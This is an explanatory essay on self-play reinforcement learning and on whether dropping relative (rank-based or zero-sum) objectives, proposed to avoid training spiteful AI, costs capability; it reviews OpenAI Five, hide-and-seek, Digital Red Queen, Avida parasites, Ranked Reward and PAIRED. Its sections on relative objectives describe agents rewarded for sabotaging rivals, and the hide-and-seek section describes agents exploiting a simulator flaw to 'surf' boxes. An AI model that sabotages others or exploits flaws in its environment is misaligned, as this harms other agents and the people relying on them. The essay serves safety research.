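# Self-Play Without Relative Objectives: Automatic Curricula and the Cost of Removing Competition

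## Self-play, relative objectives and the proposal to drop them

Self-play trains an AI system by having it interact with copies of itself, either the current version or versions saved earlier in training. It belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent observes the state of an environment, takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and gradually adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In self-play, part of the environment is another learner, so an agent that improves also meets a better opponent in its next game. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2024) lists Go, chess, poker and video games among the successes of self-play, with strategies that surpass human expertise.

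In outline, the developer keeps a pool of policies. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that determines what an agent does based on what it observes. Each new policy trains against opponents drawn from the pool and then joins it, and the next draw depends partly on how well each member plays. The mix of current and past opponents varies. OpenAI Five, which OpenAI built for the five-a-side video game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against past versions, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

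Population-based training adds selection to learning. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that trains between 10 and 80 agents in parallel, each with its own settings, such as the learning rate. In one version, the algorithm ranks the agents by recent reward, replaces each agent in the bottom 20% with a copy of one from the top 20%, and slightly changes the copied settings before training continues. This is rank-based selection, because an agent's survival depends on its rank rather than its absolute score. On a set of 3D tasks, the method reached 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for a random search with the same number of agents. The agents in these experiments did not play one another, so none could lower another's score. When members of a population do play one another, an agent can also rise in the ranking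 by lowering the others' scores.

Whether that is worth doing depends on the game. In a constant-sum game, the players' scores always add up to the same total, which is zero in a zero-sum game. Chess is constant-sum if a win counts 1 point and a draw half a point each. In a general-sum game, the total depends on what the players do, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In Zhang and colleagues' version, two prisoners who both lie serve two years each, and two who both confess serve seven each. If only one confesses, the confessor serves one year and the other prisoner serves eight. The combined sentence ranges from 4 to 14 years, so the prisoners share an interest in reducing it, though their interests also conflict.

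### Three objectives from one formula

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, wanted a single game that they could make competitive or cooperative at will. They took Deal or No Deal, a negotiation in which two players divide a handful of books, hats and balls that each of them values differently, and both score zero if they fail to agree. Let X be the first player's score and Y the second player's. The first player's reward is then

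R1 = X + λY

and the second player's is the same with X and Y exchanged. The number λ (lambda) is the weight on the other agent's score, and it can lie anywhere from −1 to 1.

At λ = 0 the reward is the agent's own score, which is the absolute objective. At λ = −1 it is the agent's score minus the other's, which is a relative objective, as is a reward for rank. At λ = 1 it is the sum of all scores, which is the welfare objective. *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2015) had already varied the rewards of the video game Pong from competitive to collaborative in a similar way.

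The scores in Deal or No Deal are general-sum, and λ changes only the players' rewards. At λ = −1, one player's reward is X − Y and the other's is Y − X, so the rewards always sum to zero. A relative objective therefore makes the learners' rewards zero-sum in any two-player game.

Here is an example where the three differ. If agent 1 leaves its rival alone, both score 5. If it diverts some effort from its own task to sabotage the rival, it scores 4 and the rival scores 1.

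| Objective | λ | Agent 1's reward if it leaves the rival alone (5, 5) | Agent 1's reward if it sabotages (4, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Relative | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Welfare | 1 | 10 | 5 |

The relative objective is the only objective that rewards sabotage, but rank-based selection rewards it too. If sabotage changes two players' scores from (5, 5) to (4, 1), the saboteur moves from a tie to first place even though its own score falls.

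The weight λ on the rival's score need not be close to −1 for sabotage to raise agent 1's reward. Sabotage lowers agent 1's score by one point and the rival's by four, so it changes agent 1's reward by −1 − 4λ, which is positive for any λ below −0.25. More generally, if harming the rival lowers the agent's score by c points and the rival's by d, it raises the agent's reward whenever λ is below −c/d. If it doesn't lower the agent's own score, any negative weight is enough. Such sabotage is impossible in a constant-sum game, where the total score could not fall from 10 to 5 and where absolute and relative objectives coincide.

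OpenAI Five trained under a relative objective. Only one team can win a game of Dota 2, but the developers also gave smaller rewards during play, including 0.006 per unit of gold and −1 for a hero's death, and both teams can collect gold at the same time. To make the rewards zero-sum, they subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. When one of five enemy heroes dies, the −1 lowers the enemy average by 0.2, so every hero on the other side gains 0.2 from the subtraction alone (before a scaling factor for game time). Within each team, the developers blended each hero's own reward with the team average. They raised the weight on the average, called team spirit, from 0.3 to 1.0 during training, at which point all five heroes shared rewards equally. One system can thus put a negative weight on some agents' rewards and a positive weight on others'.

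### Why relative objectives might teach spite

The proposal to drop relative objectives comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on conflict between advanced AI systems and other ways AI could lead to especially bad outcomes. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it intrinsically wants to frustrate other agents' preferences. This definition includes a general taste for harm, vengefulness, and hostility to a particular group, but not punishing a cheat purely to deter future cheating.

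They worry about spite mainly because of its effect on conflict. A spiteful agent values its rival's losses, so it sees a destructive fight as less bad, and victory as better, than an indifferent agent would. They focus on preferences because agents generally act to preserve the ones they have, so reducing spite might still do some good in a system that its developers had otherwise failed to align.

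Macé and colleagues describe several ways training could produce spite, including through relative objectives. Suppose a developer puts several agents in one environment and keeps the one with the highest fitness. An agent can improve its chance of survival by raising its own fitness or by lowering everyone else's, so harming others becomes a direct proxy for success. The researchers expect many zero-sum games in the training mix to create similar pressure, because an agent does best in those games by minimising the other's reward.

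Relative selection rewards harmful behaviour when harming others takes little enough from an agent's own payoff, which follows from simple arithmetic. The claim that an agent trained this way will develop a lasting preference for harm, and keep it in situations where harm earns it nothing, is a conjecture about how neural networks generalise. The agent might instead learn only that sabotage works in this particular game. Macé and colleagues say they are not confident that anyone can reduce spite in misaligned systems, and they find it very unclear how an AI's goals will relate to the design of its training. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also warns that selection on relative performance could favour conflict-prone dispositions, but it lists as "largely unanswered" the question of whether agents rewarded on relative performance are more conflict-prone than those rewarded on absolute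 performance.

A commenter on the forum version of *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* also pointed out that the comparison with human evolution holds only if training includes a phase of competition between agents, which language model training did not include at the time. Some newer methods do. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains language models to reason by self-play on two-player zero-sum language games. *Stratagem* (2026) defines its competitive games by the condition r0 + r1 = 0, so whatever one copy of the model gains, the other loses.

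In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the same incentive in research competitions. Researchers who look for good strategies in games like the repeated prisoner's dilemma often run a tournament. People submit programs, every program plays every other, and the organiser gives a prize to the top of the table. Suppose a program can occasionally lower its opponent's score by 100 points without being detected or losing any points itself. If prizes were proportional to points, there would be no reason to do this. If prizes depend on rank, there is always a reason, because the opponent may drop below the program in the table. It would even be worth giving up a tiny amount of the program's own score to do it.

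How much this matters depends on the game and the number of participants. Oesterheld guesses that the effect is small in the simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments that people have run, because they offer few ways to hurt others at little loss to oneself. A contest between two participants is fully zero-sum. In a large field, a randomly chosen opponent is unlikely to be a close rival, so harming it gains little. The exception is a large field with only two serious contenders who can recognise each other.

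His remedy is to split the entrants at random into groups A and B, let programs play only against the other group, and rank them only within their own. Nobody's rank then depends on the score of anyone they play. With 40 entrants, however, each program meets about 20 opponents instead of 39, so the organiser learns less about how good it is. That matters less as the field grows, but so does the original problem. A developer could split a population of agents in training in the same way, and could still rank them while they trained against opponents.

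### The two proposals and what they might cost

Two of the changes that Macé and colleagues suggest bear on self-play. The first is to select models on absolute rather than relative performance wherever candidate models interact. The second is to replace zero-sum games in the training mix with tasks that select for the same capabilities without selecting for spite. They make an exception to the second for alignment schemes that are adversarial by design, such as Debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge.

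The first proposal changes only the reward or the selection rule. The agents can keep playing the same general-sum game against the same opponents, but the developer stops counting the opponents' scores. This has no effect in a zero-sum game, where an agent's own score already determines its opponent's. To remove the pressure from chess, a developer would have to stop training on chess, which is the second proposal. That looks much harder, because the developer would then need to find another task that teaches whatever the agents were learning from chess.

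Absolute scoring would not remove every pressure towards spite. In a game like Chicken, a player gains less by holding course the more likely the other player is to do the same, so a reputation for spite can raise an agent's score by making others give way. Macé and colleagues therefore suggest removing such games from training as well. They recognise that this advice could backfire, since an AI with good values and a known lack of spite might get worse deals from misaligned rivals. They expect this effect to be small, partly because other agents may know little about what shaped the AI's preferences. Overall, they judge reducing spite only moderately more likely to do good than harm.

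They list, among the problems still to solve, demonstrating that interventions against spite don't significantly harm competitiveness. They don't say how to measure that, but other writers on AI safety have. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, splits competitiveness into two questions: whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the training procedure without losing that lead, and whether the finished system does what people want advanced AI for. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* expresses lost performance as the extra computing power the safer model needs at run time to get back to the old level. If the model always needs to produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measures either the capability lost on a fixed set of tests or the amount of training compute equivalent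 to that loss.

The last of these nearly fits the argument about self-play. The competitiveness cost of a safety change is the capability a developer loses at a fixed training budget, or the extra budget it takes to reach the same capability. As a made-up example, suppose that after 1,000 hours of computing, agents trained on a relative objective solve 80% of a test set and agents trained on an absolute objective solve 74%, and that the second group takes 1,300 hours to reach 80%. The competitiveness cost is 6 percentage points, or 30% more training.

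A fair test of dropping the relative objective has to measure something that a developer would want from the agent anyway. A head-to-head ranking would put the saboteur in the example above ahead of its rival, even though the saboteur scores 4 when it could have scored 5. Such a ranking would therefore make dropping the relative objective look like a loss of skill.

Whether developers would drop relative objectives depends partly on how much performance they would lose. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) notes that developers are more likely to adopt safety techniques that are simple to implement and do little damage to general capabilities, and *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* suggests that in a competitive market even a 10% loss in performance might be prohibitive.

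Dropping relative objectives could greatly weaken self-play in particular, because agents that exploit each other's weaknesses force each other to improve. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls this effect critical to the success of superhuman systems such as the Go program AlphaGo. The result is an autocurriculum, a sequence of challenges generated by the learning process itself rather than by a designer. Reinforcement learning also depends on differences in reward between attempts to determine which behaviour to strengthen, and a relative objective supplies some of those differences. The open questions are how much of this training signal is lost when a developer stops rewarding agents for their rivals' losses, and whether the curriculum is lost too.

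## The case that learning needs improving opponents

The simplest argument for keeping competition in training is that an agent runs out of things to learn when its environment stops changing. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a one-player version of Go. The player puts black stones on a 19 by 19 board and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge, and a player who has found it by trial and error has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after every black one, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

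Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind call the general difficulty the "problem problem". An agent gets only as clever as its environments require, so to make it more capable, a developer has to keep building harder and more varied environments, which is about as laborious as designing video games. They suggest that life on Earth avoided this bottleneck because species are part of one another's environments. For example, when early photosynthesisers filled the atmosphere with oxygen, they changed the conditions for every later organism.

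In their terms, a challenge is a change in how well one policy does compared with others, and an exogenous challenge comes from outside the learner, typically from a rival. In a two-player zero-sum game, player 2 creates an exogenous challenge by switching to a strategy that changes player 1's best response, which is the strategy that scores highest against player 2. They also describe challenges that come from conflict inside a group, which matter more for cooperative training.

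Suppose player 1 scores 2 with either of its two strategies as long as player 2 plays strategy A. Player 1 then has nothing to learn. If player 2 switches to strategy B, player 1's strategies score 3 and 0, so player 1 has to learn which one is better. Once it does, player 2 has a reason to switch again. Carrying out a strategy may also be harder than choosing it. In a physical game, the agent has to learn the long sequence of small movements that the strategy requires, so each switch by the rival can require a new skill. The agent explores new behaviour just by seeking reward, because the behaviour that earns reward keeps changing.

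A defender of relative objectives can add that an opponent with a relative objective looks for weaknesses even when exploiting them lowers its own score, while one with an absolute objective looks only for weaknesses that raise its score when exploited. In the earlier sabotage example, a rival that only met agents with absolute objectives would never need to learn to resist sabotage.

### Why even matches preserve the training signal

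There is a statistical side to the argument too. Take a game in which the agent receives a reward R of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and let p be its probability of winning. The average of R is p. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the average of R² is also p, so the variance of the reward is

Var(R) = p − p² = p(1 − p)

This is largest, at 0.25, when p = 0.5, and it is zero when the agent always wins or always loses.

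The variance of the reward matters because it limits the gradient these agents learn from. Policy-gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms, make an action more likely if better-than-average rewards follow it and less likely if worse ones do. Let θ be one of the network's adjustable numbers, and let s be the amount by which a small increase in θ would raise the log-probability of the actions the agent took, per unit of increase. Against a fixed opponent, the slope of p with respect to θ is the covariance of R and s. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the slope is at most √(p(1 − p)) times the standard deviation of s. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the variance of the reward falls from 0.25 to 0.0475, and √(p(1 − p)) falls from 0.5 to about 0.22.

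On a fixed task, p rises as the agent learns, and the training signal gradually runs out. In self-play, the opponent improves too. Two identical copies playing a symmetric game without draws each win half the time, however good they are, so the variance stays at 0.25. Draws lower the variance. If a draw counts as 0.5 and a share d of games end in draws, the variance for evenly matched players is (1 − d)/4. For two chess programs that draw 90% of their games, that is 0.025, less than the variance on the task mastered to 95%. Unequal roles can also lower the variance, because one side may win most of the time even when the same network plays both.

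The loss is easiest to see in methods that compare attempts within a batch. One is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which developers widely use to train language models on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the algorithm subtracts the batch's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. Despite its name, GRPO doesn't use a relative objective in the sense used here, because the attempts don't interact and none can lower another's reward. If the attempts are all right or all wrong, every difference is zero and, according to *LEEPS* (2026), so is the "advantage" that determines what the algorithm strengthens. If each of eight independent attempts has probability p of being right, the chance of this is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

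| Success rate p | Variance p(1 − p) | Chance that all eight attempts score alike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 16.8% |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 66.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 92.3% |

With batches of eight attempts, a developer needs about three times as many batches at p = 0.95 as at p = 0.5 to get the same number that contain both a success and a failure, and about thirteen times as many at p = 0.99. Larger batches help, since only about 4% of batches of 64 attempts have the same outcome throughout at p = 0.95, but each one requires eight times as many attempts.

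Experiments with language models support this. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined training on 190 maths problems that a small model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The advantage signal vanished, and the updates came mainly from a separate term that keeps the model close to its starting point. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the share of problems solved on every attempt grows during training, so a fixed set of problems contributes less and less.

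Problems that are too hard waste attempts in the same way. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that when all rewards in a batch are identical, it is most often because every attempt failed. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's relative test performance. Self-play avoids this problem as well. A beginner that wins one game in a thousand against an expert would lose every game in 99.2% of eight-game batches, but it can beat another beginner about half the time. For Leibo and colleagues, the main idea of self-play is that the agent always has a partner that is neither too strong nor too weak.

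Some newer methods do extract a signal from uniform batches. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes one that uses the model's uncertainty about each word it generates. So a uniform batch provides no learning signal only when the algorithm relies on comparing rewards within it.

Variance is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of learning. If two players bet on a fair coin, each wins half the time and the variance stays at 0.25, but nothing they do affects the result, so the covariance between R and s is zero. Evenly matched copies can also cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, relearning old counters without improving at anything else. They win 50% of their games against each other at every skill level, so a developer can't use that win rate to tell whether they are getting better.

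But having something left to learn matters more than keeping the variance high. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on a fixed task can improve by at most five percentage points, however much training signal its developer extracts from the remaining failures. The solitary Go player has the same problem, and no change to the training algorithm solves it.

### The Red Queen and the record of self-play

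Biologists make a similar argument. The Red Queen hypothesis, from a 1973 paper by Leigh Van Valen, holds that species have to keep evolving just to maintain their fitness relative to competitors that are evolving too. It is named after a character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run constantly to stay where she is. In an arms race, the changes also escalate, as when faster cheetahs favour faster gazelles, which in turn favour faster cheetahs. Leibo and colleagues discuss a similar theory of human intelligence, in which people had to manipulate increasingly clever rivals to climb their group's hierarchy, and this favoured larger brains until anatomy set a limit.

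Self-play has a long record of success in games. TD-Gammon became the first program to play backgammon competitively with human experts. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by repeating three steps. It used its current estimates of good moves and positions to guide a search, played the better moves the search found, and learned improved estimates from the resulting games. AlphaGo Zero, a closely related Go program, rediscovered several *joseki*, standard move sequences that human players know well, and later in training replaced some of them with new variations. Training it to imitate a fixed set of human games would not have rewarded that change.

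All of these are zero-sum games, in which absolute and relative objectives coincide. The results are strong evidence that an agent can learn a lot from opponents that improve with it, but they can't show what a developer would lose by dropping a relative objective in a game where the two differ.

Leibo and colleagues also describe a method, Malthusian reinforcement learning, that creates competitive pressure in a wider range of games. The number of players varies, and each subpopulation grows in proportion to its success. Where resources are limited, a successful policy crowds its own environment, and a policy that worked for a small population may stop working for a large one. They report that this pushed agents out of poor solutions where the best single-agent methods got stuck. Because the pressure comes from scarcity, the reward doesn't need to subtract the other players' scores.

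### Hide-and-seek

The best-known demonstration of an autocurriculum is OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019), in which one to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Each game lasted 240 time steps. During the first 40%, the seekers couldn't move and neither team scored. After that, the hiders received +1 whenever all of them were out of sight and −1 whenever a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The only other part of the reward was a penalty for straying too far outside the play area, so agents received no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

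At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to push boxes together into a shelter and lock them. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to bring a ramp to the shelter and jump in. After only about 10 million more, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building the shelter.

The progression continued past the point where Baker and colleagues expected it to end. After 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to take a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, and "surf" the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, and any box they held moved with them. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

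This closely fits the account of exogenous challenges. A shelter worked against seekers that could only run, but it stopped working once the seekers learned to use ramps. The seekers' progress created the task of defending against ramps, so nobody had to design it.

But competition wasn't enough by itself. When the researchers removed the walls and put one agent on each team, the agents had less to discover, and the progression stopped after two stages. Training also depended on batch size. With the default of 64,000, agents reached ramp defence after 132.3 million games and 34 hours, while runs with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 never converged.

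Baker and colleagues also trained agents using curiosity instead of the game. One method rewarded agents for reaching states they had rarely visited. When the researchers defined a state only by the boxes' positions on the floor, the agents learned to move around and push the boxes. When the definition also included rotation and velocity, or everything the agents could observe, they moved the boxes much less. Random network distillation, a curiosity method for more complex observations, did slightly better with the full description. The curious agents therefore needed a designer to specify which parts of the world were interesting, while the hide-and-seek agents learned this through competition.

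The researchers then retrained both kinds of agent on five new tasks and compared them with agents that started from scratch. Agents from hide-and-seek learned faster and ended with a higher reward on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking several boxes in an unknown order, and placing boxes on marked sites. The differences on these tasks were not drastic. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse than the curious agents at keeping count of boxes that had disappeared behind a wall, and learned to build a shelter slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch.

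Progress in the game was also an unreliable predictor of progress on these tasks. On the task of locking a box and returning, agents from the last stage did 20% better than agents from the first. On the building tasks, hundreds of millions of additional games made little difference, and agents that had only learned to run and chase did about as well as agents that had learned to build shelters.

Hide-and-seek does not isolate the effect of relative reward. The two teams' rewards are exact opposites, so a relative objective would only double them. The curiosity comparison doesn't isolate the effect either, because it removes both the opposing team and the game's reward.

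In a variation on the game, hiders also earned points for eating food while hidden. The agents still went through four stages, up to ramp defence. This suggests that a curriculum can appear without a constant total reward, but hiding and seeking still earned exactly opposite rewards.

### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a series of opponents teaches more general skills than a single one. It uses Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs called warriors share one block of computer memory. Each tries to crash the others and keep running. Because the memory doesn't distinguish code from data, a warrior can overwrite its opponents' instructions, copy itself or change its own code during the battle.

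The researchers had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write warriors and propose changes to them. A search algorithm tested each new version in battle. It sorted warriors into many styles of play, based on how many processes they started and how much memory they covered, and kept the best warrior it had found for each style. The search did significantly worse when the researchers kept only a single best warrior, especially in later rounds.

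They first ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written warriors. Of these opponents, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior. But the average evolved warrior could beat or tie with only 27.9% of them, because each had specialised in its own opponent. This was still much better than the language model's warriors without any search, which beat 1.7% on average.

Next, they let the opponents accumulate. Each of 96 runs began with a different human-written warrior. The search evolved a champion to beat it, then a second champion to beat both, and so on. The researchers measured generality as the share of 317 human-written warriors that a champion could beat or tie with, and average generality rose from round to round. Sakana AI, where several of the researchers work, stresses in its summary, *Digital Red Queen*, that the method achieves this without optimising directly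 against a large set of human-designed programs. One champion beat 80.13% of the 317 warriors and beat or tied with 84.54%, but the researchers chose it as an example of a strong warrior, so it isn't typical.

Kumar and colleagues also varied how many past champions each new warrior had to face. Generality rose at every setting, even when the only opponent was the latest champion. A longer history mainly reduced rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which warrior A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Going from one past champion to ten cut the number of these cycles by 77%. Independent runs also came to behave more alike, while their source code stayed as varied as before. This suggests that the runs were finding strategies that work against many opponents, rather than strategies suited only to their own past opponents.

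The comparison between one opponent and many is confounded by the amount of search. Each new round starts from all the previous champions, so a warrior from a late round benefits from far more search than a warrior from a single round, and this may explain some of the increase in generality. A run that spent the same total effort against one unchanging opponent would help to separate the effect of search from the effect of facing more opponents. However, the single-opponent runs produced narrow specialists, so it is doubtful that more search against one opponent would have produced much generality.

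Digital Red Queen doesn't isolate relative reward either. A battle between N warriors awards N points in total, at a steady rate, and the warriors still running at each moment split the points awarded then. The scoring is therefore constant-sum throughout the experiment, while the opponents change. Old champions also stop evolving once they join the pool, so the opponents respond to the learner only in that each new champion becomes an opponent for the next one.

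### Digital parasites

An older experiment directly tests whether opponents have to respond. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) used Avida, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves with occasional mutations and so evolve by natural selection. Host programs obtain the resources they need to reproduce by performing any of nine logic functions. The programs have only one built-in logic operation, NAND, and the study measured a function's complexity by the minimum number of NAND operations needed to compute it. NOT takes one, while EQU, the hardest function, takes five, and even the shortest program that performs EQU needs nearly 20 instructions that work together precisely. Harder functions earned no greater reward, so hosts had no direct reason to evolve them.

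Half of the populations also contained parasites. A parasite can infect a host if both perform at least one of the same functions, and it then takes 80% of the host's processing time. All populations began with hosts that could perform only NOT. EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without. To find out why, Zaman and colleagues interfered with the parasites in several ways.

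| Treatment | What the parasites did | How complex the hosts became |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coevolution | Evolved in response to the hosts | Most complex |
| Removal | Disappeared halfway through | Less than with coevolution, more than without parasites |
| Frozen | Kept the mix of types from the midpoint of a coevolution run | Less than with coevolution, more than without parasites |
| Replayed | Changed as they had in an earlier run, whatever the current hosts did | Less than with coevolution, more than without parasites |
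| Single mutants | Faced the hosts one at a time, with one new mutant on each side per round | No different from having no parasites |
| No parasites | Absent throughout | Least complex |

The frozen and replayed treatments are the most useful for the argument about self-play. Hosts that faced a difficult but unchanging set of parasites did better than hosts without any, and so did hosts whose parasites changed according to a script. Neither group did as well as the hosts whose parasites could respond to them. A weakness of the replayed treatment is that the hosts drove the parasites extinct in 30 populations, compared with 12 under coevolution, and then had no opponents for the rest of the run. But a defender of self-play would also expect this of opponents that can't adapt.

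Zaman and colleagues reject a simple arms race as a sufficient explanation. In Avida, a complex function gives a host no special protection, because any parasite that performs the same function can infect it. Hosts and parasites could therefore have alternated between two easy functions forever. The parasite population prevented this by keeping the ability to infect earlier types of host. Individual parasites often performed four or five functions, while most hosts performed only one. A host that returned to an old function would meet parasites that could already infect it, so the safe functions were those hosts had not yet tried, which were usually harder.

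The single-mutant treatment supports this explanation, because it removed the variety of parasites and the gain in complexity disappeared. Developers keep past versions of an agent in the pool of opponents for much the same reason, as OpenAI did with OpenAI Five.

Coevolution also made the hosts better at evolving. Mutations that swapped one function for another in a single step were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. *Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes* (Gupta, Zaman and colleagues, 2022) later studied the same idea in bacteriophage lambda, a virus that infects bacteria.

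Of the experiments described here, the Avida experiment comes closest to separating the effect of responsive opponents from that of relative reward. A host benefits from keeping its own processing time but gains nothing extra when a parasite fails, so λ = 0 between hosts and parasites in the formula R1 = X + λY. Hosts compete with one another for limited space, but they did so in the populations without parasites too, so this competition can't explain the difference between populations with and without parasites. The result is good evidence that responsive opponents can drive learning further than a fixed environment, and it suggests that they can do so without any reward for the other side's losses.

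EQU has also evolved without parasites. Zaman and colleagues cite an earlier Avida study in which 23 of 50 populations evolved the function because the experimenters rewarded the other eight functions, with larger rewards for the harder ones. The experimenters had to design those rewards in advance, whereas the parasites made the easy functions risky without anyone planning it.

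## The case that learning needs tasks of the right difficulty, not rivals

The parasites in Avida and the seekers in hide-and-seek both kept turning tasks the learner had mastered into tasks it sometimes failed. Perhaps that is all a rival contributes. An agent can learn from a task while its success rate p is well away from 0 and 1, and p(1 − p) has no term for an opponent. If a developer can keep p in that range by raising the pass mark, choosing the next task or training a second model to write tasks, the agent should keep improving without a rival.

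When defenders of self-play say its main benefit is a partner that is neither too strong nor too weak, they partly concede that learning needs tasks of the right difficulty, not rivals. On this view, a rival is a convenient way to set the difficulty, but it is risky if competing also teaches the agent spite.

### Competing with one's own past scores

Laterre, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Ranked Reward*, wanted to bring the benefits of self-play to single-player puzzles. They used bin packing, in which the agent places boxes one at a time, aiming to fit them into the smallest possible container. They made each puzzle by cutting up a square or a cube, so a perfect packing always exists. In two dimensions, the agent's score is the perfect container's width plus height divided by the width plus height of the agent's container. If the pieces of a 10 by 10 square end up in a 12 by 10 rectangle,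 the score is 20/22, or about 0.91.

The algorithm then turns this absolute score into a win or a loss. It stores the agent's last 250 scores and sets a threshold from them, such as the 75th percentile. A packing that scores above the threshold earns +1, and one that scores below it earns −1. A tie earns +1 or −1 at random, so the agent can't win consistently without improving, but a perfect packing always counts as a win.

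Suppose the agent's last eight scores are 0.70, 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.84, 0.88 and 0.90. The 75th percentile is 0.84, so a packing that scores 0.86 counts as a win. After more training, the last eight scores are 0.86, 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.95. The threshold is now 0.92, so a score of 0.86 counts as a loss.

With the threshold at the 50th percentile, the agent wins about half the time however good it gets, until perfect packings become common. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the variance of the outcome stays near 0.25, the same as between evenly matched players. The variance is about 0.19 at the 75th percentile and 0.09 at the 90th. Laterre and colleagues compare raising the percentile to facing a stronger opponent.

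They trained agents on ten-item puzzles and then tested them on larger ones. These are the average scores in three dimensions for the trained networks, without any search at test time:

| Items | No ranking | 50th percentile | 75th percentile | 90th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.807 | 0.902 | 0.903 | 0.871 |
| 20 | 0.769 | 0.850 | 0.840 | 0.832 |
| 30 | 0.770 | 0.844 | 0.815 | 0.815 |
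| 50 | 0.762 | 0.838 | 0.816 | 0.817 |

Ranking clearly helped here but made little difference in two dimensions. There, the 50th-percentile agent scored 0.953 on ten items, compared with 0.938 for the unranked agent, and both scored 0.960 on fifty. The 75th-percentile agent did slightly worse than the unranked one at every size.

The comparison also changes two things at once, because ranking both turns a graded score into a win or a loss and moves the threshold for winning. In two dimensions, a perfect packing scored 1.0 and the next best about 0.96, and Laterre and colleagues suspect that the unranked agent had trouble telling them apart. They didn't train an agent with a fixed threshold, which would have shown how much of the gain came from moving it.

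The reward depends on how the agent's score ranks against its own past scores, so there is nobody to sabotage. A developer could use the same method in a game with several players. In the earlier sabotage example, the agent scores 5 if it leaves its rival alone and 4 if it attacks, and 5 ranks higher than 4 among its past scores whatever happens to the rival.

A real rival does have the advantage that both players face the same game. When an agent competes with its past scores, a good performance on a hard puzzle can count as a loss. Laterre and colleagues tried having the agent play the same puzzle several times, which would correct for this, but it made no difference because their puzzles were all about equally hard.

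Ranked Reward also doesn't create new tasks, so an agent that packs every ten-item puzzle perfectly has nothing left to learn, like the solitary Go player.

### Choosing tasks by learnability or regret

A developer who can vary the task can go further. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) start from an environment with some features left open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and ask how to set them. Placing walls at random rarely produces anything that looks like a maze. An adversary rewarded whenever the agent fails can simply wall off the goal.

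Their method, PAIRED, trains three policies. A designer lays out a maze. The protagonist, which is the agent the developer actually wants, attempts it, and so does a second agent called the antagonist. The designer's reward is the regret:

regret = antagonist's return − protagonist's return

If the maze is impossible, both agents fail and the regret is zero. If it is trivial, both succeed and the regret is zero again. The designer earns reward only for mazes that the antagonist handles better than the protagonist. Here are three made-up mazes, with learnability calculated from the protagonist's success rate:

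| Maze | Antagonist succeeds | Protagonist succeeds | Pure adversary's reward | Regret | Learnability p(1 − p) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal walled off | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty room | 100% | 100% | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Winding corridor | 80% | 30% | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.21 |

The pure adversary chooses the walled-off goal, while a designer rewarded for regret or learnability chooses the corridor. Once the protagonist catches up with the antagonist there, the regret disappears and the designer has to find something harder. In the experiments, agents trained with PAIRED learned more complex behaviour than agents trained with random or purely adversarial designers, and did better in unfamiliar environments.

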